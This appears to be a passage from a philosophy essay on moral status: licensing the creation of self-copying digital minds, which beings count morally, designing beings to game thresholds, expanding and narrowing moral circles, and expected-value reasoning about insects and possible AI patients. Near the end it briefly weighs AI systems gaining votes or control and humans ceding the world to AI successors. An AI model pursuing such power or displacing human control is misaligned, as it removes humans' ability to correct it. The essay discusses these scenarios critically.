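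The children would then get full shares, and the neighbours would lose nothing. But the rule would make parenthood a privilege of the rich unless everyone started with similar resources. John Stuart Mill, whom Olsaretti also quotes, thought the state could forbid marriage between couples who could not support a family. Few people would accept such a law today, and most pregnancies begin without anyone seeking permission.

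Requiring payment in advance is easier to justify when a company is creating software minds. Bostrom and Shulman argue that reproductive freedom has to be adapted to AI systems that can copy themselves, much as campaign finance laws restrict what billionaires may spend on political speech. They think the speed of copying is reason enough for different rules, without treating digital minds as less important.

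Suppose a government guarantees every mind one unit of income from a fund of a million units. A population that starts with one mind and doubles every 25 years would use up the fund in about 500 years. If it doubled every day, it would use up the fund in 20 days. Any society that promised support to everyone would eventually have to limit reproduction or find new resources, but digital minds could multiply so quickly that it would have to do this before its parliament could meet.

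Digital copying also weakens the best reply to Hardin, which is that children often reject their parents' attitudes. An exact copy of a mind that wants to multiply will want to multiply too. Bostrom and Shulman warn that without regulation, the values of whatever reproduces fastest in the short run could replace those of existing governments and electorates. We also can't rely on parental affection, since many of the creators would be companies or states. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that regulators should prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives, whether because of their design or because of how others would treat them.

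Enforcing such rules would be intrusive. A person could make and mistreat thousands of minds on a computer at home without anyone knowing, so Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to monitor any hardware capable of running them. They suggest digital inspectors that examine a computer, report any crimes, and then forget everything else.

Even with good inspectors, a company might create a million minds without a licence and then go bankrupt, leaving nobody to pay for their electricity. The state could punish the directors and deny the minds votes to deter others, but it would still have to decide whether to keep the minds running at public expense. Switching them off would punish them for a decision they had no say in.

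## Fixing which kinds of being count

Deciding whether to keep the bankrupt company's million minds running is hard only if they can feel something. If they can't, switching them off harms nobody, and the state can use the electricity for a hospital instead. The rules about which individuals count don't settle whether the minds can feel. A presentist, for example, counts everyone who exists today, but still has to know whether that includes a program.

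A morality could fix a *list of kinds*, such as humans, or humans and great apes. This is looser than a rigid list of individuals, because Ada's children are included once they are born. A morality could instead fix a *criterion*, such as the ability to suffer. It could also leave the criterion open and fix only a *procedure* for revising it, such as having a panel review the latest science and arguments every ten years.

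Philosophers disagree about what makes a being count morally. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo describes several candidates, including rationality, being alive, and sentience, the ability to have good or bad conscious experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Some people think only species and ecosystems count for their own sake, and that an individual animal matters as a cell matters to a body. Sebo assumes for the sake of argument that sentience is enough.

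### Three test cases

Suppose divers find a deep-sea animal that feels pain, a laboratory raises an animal with both human and chimpanzee cells (a chimera), and a company designs a software mind to fall just short of the rule's requirements.

| | Human-only list | Sentience as criterion | Panel that revises the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea animal | excluded | included | included now or after a later review |
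| Chimera | unclear | included if it can suffer | the panel decides, perhaps after the animal has died |
| Mind designed to fall short | excluded, however capable | excluded | the panel can move the line, and the company can redesign the mind |

In *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Clarke and Savulescu (2021) explain the problems with using a list of species to decide who counts. Evolution leaves no sharp boundaries between species, and some hybrids and chimeras belong to no species. A list also ignores what an individual can do. McMahan imagines a superchimp, a chimpanzee given the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child, perhaps by gene editing. Most people would want to give it the same protection as the child, but a list of species would treat it like any other chimpanzee.

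People who think only humans count fully often say that species matters because typical adult humans can reason and plan. But that does not easily explain why a human infant should count fully when an animal with a more developed mind does not. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans more directly, arguing that "it's a human being" is a real reason to favour someone, while "he's white" is not. Clarke and Savulescu suspect that "it's a human being" appeals to us as a reason because we are all human.

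One clear advantage of a list that includes all humans is that it protects infants and people with severe brain damage without testing them, whereas a rationality criterion could exclude both.

### Designing beings to fit the rule

A sharp line gives people a reason to design beings that fall on whichever side suits them. Suppose a being that scores 60 or more on a scale of mental capacity has a right not to be owned or killed, while one that scores lower has only a claim to be spared pain. A company that wants workers will build them to score 59, and Ada, who wants allies, will build hers to score 60, although the two sorts of being are almost the same.

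David DeGrazia describes a scale on which moral status rises steadily with mental capacity and levels off once a being is a person. On this scale, a worker at 59 would have nearly full status, so the company would gain little by stopping there.

If moral status kept rising with mental capacity, beings with much better minds than ours would count for more than we do. Most people think we may divert a runaway trolley away from one human and towards five sheep, and such beings might treat us as we treat the sheep. Clarke and Savulescu argue that if we can rescue either a human or a being who *might* have higher status, we should, other things equal, rescue the second. If the two have equal status, that choice is permissible, and if the second has higher status, it is required. Anyone who could build beings that might outrank us could therefore secure them priority in every such rescue without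 having to prove that they do outrank us.

Sentience is harder to exploit in this way if we weigh feelings by their strength, because a being just above the line presumably feels very little and including it barely changes the total. The bigger problem is that nobody can observe another being's sentience directly. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, describe a list of fourteen indicators of consciousness that a large team drew from neuroscientific theories. A designer could legitimately avoid duties to a moral patient by leaving out the features that produce consciousness, but removing only the outward signs would hide a patient that still exists.

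A panel could respond by changing the indicators, but designers would adapt to the new list too. If the panel could also change the criterion itself, interested parties would have a reason to try to control it. The company, for example, would have a reason to fund panel members' research if the panel could decide that only living tissue counts. If the beings the panel recognised could elect its members, Ada would have a reason to create more beings who could vote.

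### Discovery and drift

When the divers report that the deep-sea animal feels pain, people who already accept sentience as the criterion will start to count the animal. Their criterion has not changed. The animal always met it, and anyone who had been killing these animals for fun was wrong about the facts. People who used to count only rational beings and now count all sentient ones have changed their criterion, even if they always knew that dogs feel pain. Sebo thinks Western philosophers have made both kinds of change, because their predecessors overestimated what it takes to matter and underestimated how many beings have it.

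The distinction helps in assessing Singer's account of moral progress. Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* that altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and members of one's community, and that reasoning has since extended it to a widening circle. Reasoning could do this because someone who expects others to respect their interests has to say what is special about those interests, and everyone else can also answer "they're mine."

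In *Future-proof ethics*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposes deriving moral views from a few well-examined principles, so that our decisions will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. One principle is that any being capable of pleasure and suffering counts. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who accepted similar principles, opposed slavery and the criminalisation of homosexuality well before most people did.

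Sceptics replied that moral opinions merely change, and that each generation gives the name of progress to whatever changes led to its own views. *Whither Moral Progress?* raises a similar worry, that a steady fall in the difference between past and present morals might tell us nothing about improvement. Suppose a society has views on ten yes-or-no moral questions, and each century it reverses its answer to one of them, picked at random. On average, its past views would differ from today's like this:

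| Centuries ago | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered differently | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

People today would see their ancestors getting steadily closer to the truth, even though nobody had learned anything. People ten centuries from now would see the same pattern, and we would be among the ancestors who got 4.5 questions wrong.

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky answers that progress doesn't mean whatever happens to come next. He doubts that morality is objective, but still cares what a version of himself who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices. He expects most readers to agree that some changes, such as greater acceptance of homosexuality, were real improvements.

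This seems enough to show that the idea of progress makes sense, but not that the process behind those improvements is reliable. If people have become kinder mainly because being kind now requires less sacrifice, the trend might reverse in a poorer century.

Discoveries about sentience are harder to dismiss as a drift in moral tastes, since the evidence that octopuses can learn, plan and solve problems does not depend on anyone's tastes. But no experiment could show that sentience is the right criterion, so that part of the case for expanding the circle has to rest on arguments such as the one about whose interests are special.

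### Circles that narrowed

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects that the story of the expanding circle leaves out the beings people have stopped counting. Gwern's first example is the gods. In ancient Greece, a messenger could report that the god Pan had complained of neglect, and the legislature would listen respectfully and remedy it. Snakes and other sacred animals have lost their protectors. The dead also count for much less. Courts now set aside many of their instructions about property, and people have dug up Egyptian mummies to burn as fuel or grind into paint.

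Gwern thinks believers in progress count every expansion of the moral circle but dismiss the narrowings by saying that the excluded beings do not exist. This reply seems fair in the case of the gods. In a passage Gwern quotes, the writer C. S. Lewis points out that a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice has not become more humane. Similarly, if Pan never existed, people who stopped sacrificing to him were correcting a factual mistake, and a criterion of sentience never included him.

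The reply is weaker for the dead. We no longer think the dead need food, but we know as well as the Romans did that they had wishes about their estates, so ignoring those wishes is partly a change in what we think matters. The reply doesn't work at all for prisoners, because nobody doubts that they can suffer. Gwern cites a United States government estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in detention in 2008.

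In *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Rafael Ruiz (2026) distinguishes the *width* of a moral circle (who has any standing) from its *depth* (how much their interests weigh). Women usually had some standing, so much of the improvement in their treatment was a gain in depth. The abuse of prisoners is also a failure of depth.

*The moral circle is not a circle* argues that factory farming probably did not narrow the moral circle in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside it. If that is right, the harm people do can grow enormously while the circle stays the same size.

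Ruiz adds that narrowing the circle can be an improvement, for example when people stop putting sacred objects before beings with interests. Singer's account therefore describes one important kind of moral progress, but we can't use the size of the circle to measure progress in general.

### Quintillions of possible patients

Even people who accept that all and only sentient beings count may not know which beings are sentient. Sebo imagines someone who is 90 per cent confident in a theory of mind that implies plants feel nothing, and 10 per cent confident in one that implies they do feel. He thinks it would be wrong for this person to act as if the more likely theory were certain, just as it would be wrong to kill someone because a moral theory that permits it is 90 per cent likely to be true. On this view, we should give at least some consideration to every being with a non-negligible chance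 of mattering.

This brings in a vast number of beings. People farm more than 100 billion vertebrates a year, and scientists widely accept that vertebrates are sentient. Sebo thinks octopuses probably are too, but is very unsure about insects. Some mantids keep mating while their partners eat them, which suggests that they feel nothing, but flies seem to benefit from human antidepressants, which suggests the opposite. Sebo gives even nematodes, worms with only a few hundred neurons, a low but nonzero chance of being sentient. If we include the artificial minds that people may create, we may have responsibilities to quintillions of beings.

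A small chance of sentience can matter a lot when there are so many of them. *The moral light cone*, an excerpt from a review of Sebo's book *The Moral Circle*, puts the number of insects on Earth at about ten quintillion, or 10<sup>19</sup>. Suppose a policy would cost every human one unit of welfare, and would cost every insect a ten-thousandth of a unit if insects can feel:

| | Number | Chance of sentience | Loss to each if sentient | Expected loss |
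|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | certain | 1 | 8 billion |
| Insects | 10 quintillion | 1 per cent | 0.0001 | 10 trillion |

On these invented figures, the insects' expected loss is 1,250 times ours. It would still exceed ours even if their chance of sentience were only one in 100,000. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, names this kind of result with a pun on Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, agree that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization". They also note that people might find this absurd enough to reject the principles.

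Someone could create unlikely moral patients to win an argument, although nobody created the insects for that reason. Suppose Ada asks for a sack of the valley's grain to burn as fuel for a computer. One sack would run a billion simple programs for a year, and they would also do her accounts. Each program has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, and if it is, the year would be worth 0.01 units of welfare to it. The expected benefit is 10 units (a billion times a millionth times 0.01), while a farmer who ate the sack would gain only one. If the village maximises expected welfare, it should give all 120 sacks to Ada's computer and let the farmers starve, even though each program almost certainly feels nothing.

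An honest identity check could have caught Ada when she invented two farmers to collect extra grain, but this time she can tell the truth about everything, including the odds.

It also matters whether the programs' chances of being sentient are independent. If a billion different programs each had an independent one in a million chance, about 1,000 would be sentient, and at least some almost certainly would be. But if Ada's programs are all alike, either all of them are sentient or none are, so there is a 999,999 in a million chance that the grain would be wasted. The expected benefit is 10 units either way.

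### Limiting the weight of numbers

Sebo allows that we might ignore negligible chances. If the village ignored any chance below one in 10,000, Ada's programs would get no grain. But if she added features until each program's chance was one in 9,000, the expected benefit of a sack would jump from nothing to about 1,100 units. This cut-off has the same weakness as the line at 60.

A cut-off applied to each being separately would also exclude the 1,000 or so real patients among the independent programs. The village could instead consider the chance that at least one program in a group is sentient. Ada could then run a thousand different designs together, which would raise that chance to about one in 1,000 if the designs' chances were independent.

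Another response is to give some beings' interests less weight. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that an elephant's suffering matters more than a mouse's, even when both suffer equally. But if we cut the weight of insects' interests to a thousandth, their expected loss in the table is still 10 billion units, compared with 8 billion for humans. If we made the same cut for Ada's programs, she could make up for it by running more of them on each sack, as she could with the earlier discounts on newcomers' welfare and designed wants.

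Sebo suggests considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering and, all else equal, giving priority to those more likely to matter. This helps when we must choose between one octopus and one nematode, but it gives little guidance when the choice is between one octopus and a billion nematodes, because all else is then far from equal.

A third response limits how benefits add up. Karnofsky's future-proof ethics includes the claim that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. Someone who rejects this can say that no number of benefits worth 0.01 units each could justify letting a farmer starve. Unlike a discount, this limit protects the farmer no matter how many programs Ada runs.

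The limit has its own problems. Suppose saving enough people's arms is better than saving one life, and curing enough headaches is better than saving those arms, but no number of headaches outweighs a life. These judgements form a circle, so someone may be able to gain by adding an option. The limit also doesn't help if any program that is sentient would lose as much as a farmer. The village could multiply each program's loss by the program's small chance of being sentient before comparing it with a farmer's loss, but this would again ignore the real patients among the independent programs.

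The village could avoid all this by stopping Ada from making the programs. Jason Robert and Françoise Baylis similarly argue that part-human chimeras would leave us in "moral confusion", and that this is an important reason not to create them. Clarke and Savulescu answer that people already live with a good deal of confusion about foetuses, apes and patients in a persistent vegetative state. They also doubt that every society would agree not to create such beings, or that everyone would keep the agreement.

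Butlin and Lappas want research organisations to make public commitments about work on AI consciousness, even those that don't want to build a conscious system, because they might build one by accident. Such restraint is fairer than a discount because it doesn't require us to ignore anyone who exists. However, a total utilitarian would still regret any good lives that never began, and restraint doesn't settle how much the ten quintillion insects should count.

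### Which mistakes people can undo

Sebo thinks it is worse to treat someone as an object than to treat an object as someone. But both mistakes can do harm, since octopuses suffer if we wrongly exclude them and the farmers go hungry if we wrongly include Ada's programs. Butlin and Lappas warn that misplaced concern for AI systems could waste resources and political energy, and even lead to severe neglect of human welfare.

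How cautious to be depends partly on how much humans would lose. Suppose protecting a million software minds would lose humans one unit for each mind, and would spare each mind 20 units of suffering if it is sentient. If the chance that they are sentient is 10 per cent, the expected benefit is 2 million units and the loss is 1 million. Below 5 per cent, the loss would exceed the expected benefit.

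This calculation leaves out how easily people could correct a mistake later:

| Mistake | What nobody can get back | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving sentient beings unprotected | the lives of those who suffered in the meantime | humans, if they change their minds |
| Protecting beings that feel nothing | whatever the protection cost | humans |
| Giving such beings votes or control | whatever humans lose under their rule | perhaps only those beings |
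| Fixing a human-only list permanently | the welfare of every patient left off it | nobody |

In the first case, the beings who most need the correction cannot argue for it. Sebo adds that people have more often excluded too many beings than included too many. That seems right about humans and animals, but it leaves out a long history of including too many, since people sacrificed for centuries to gods who had no interests if they did not exist.

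Protecting beings that feel nothing is usually the easiest mistake to reverse, because we can stop. But a system given votes and property might defend them very effectively without feeling anything. In the extreme case, humans might willingly hand the world over to AI successors, and if those successors had no experiences, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Butlin and Lappas quote the AI pioneer Richard Sutton's view that we should not fear an "inevitable succession from humans to AI".

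A permanent rule that only humans count morally could be equally hard to undo. For instance, a very powerful AI might act only on the extrapolated wishes of humans, and those wishes might turn out to ignore all other beings.

A procedure for revising the criterion could account for these differences by requiring less evidence for protection than for power. A one-in-a-hundred chance of sentience might be enough to prohibit causing an animal or a program apparent distress, while votes and property would require much stronger evidence and a long delay. The early protections would have to demand little of others and could not include a share of the grain, since otherwise Ada would start designing programs that just met the one-in-a-hundred threshold.
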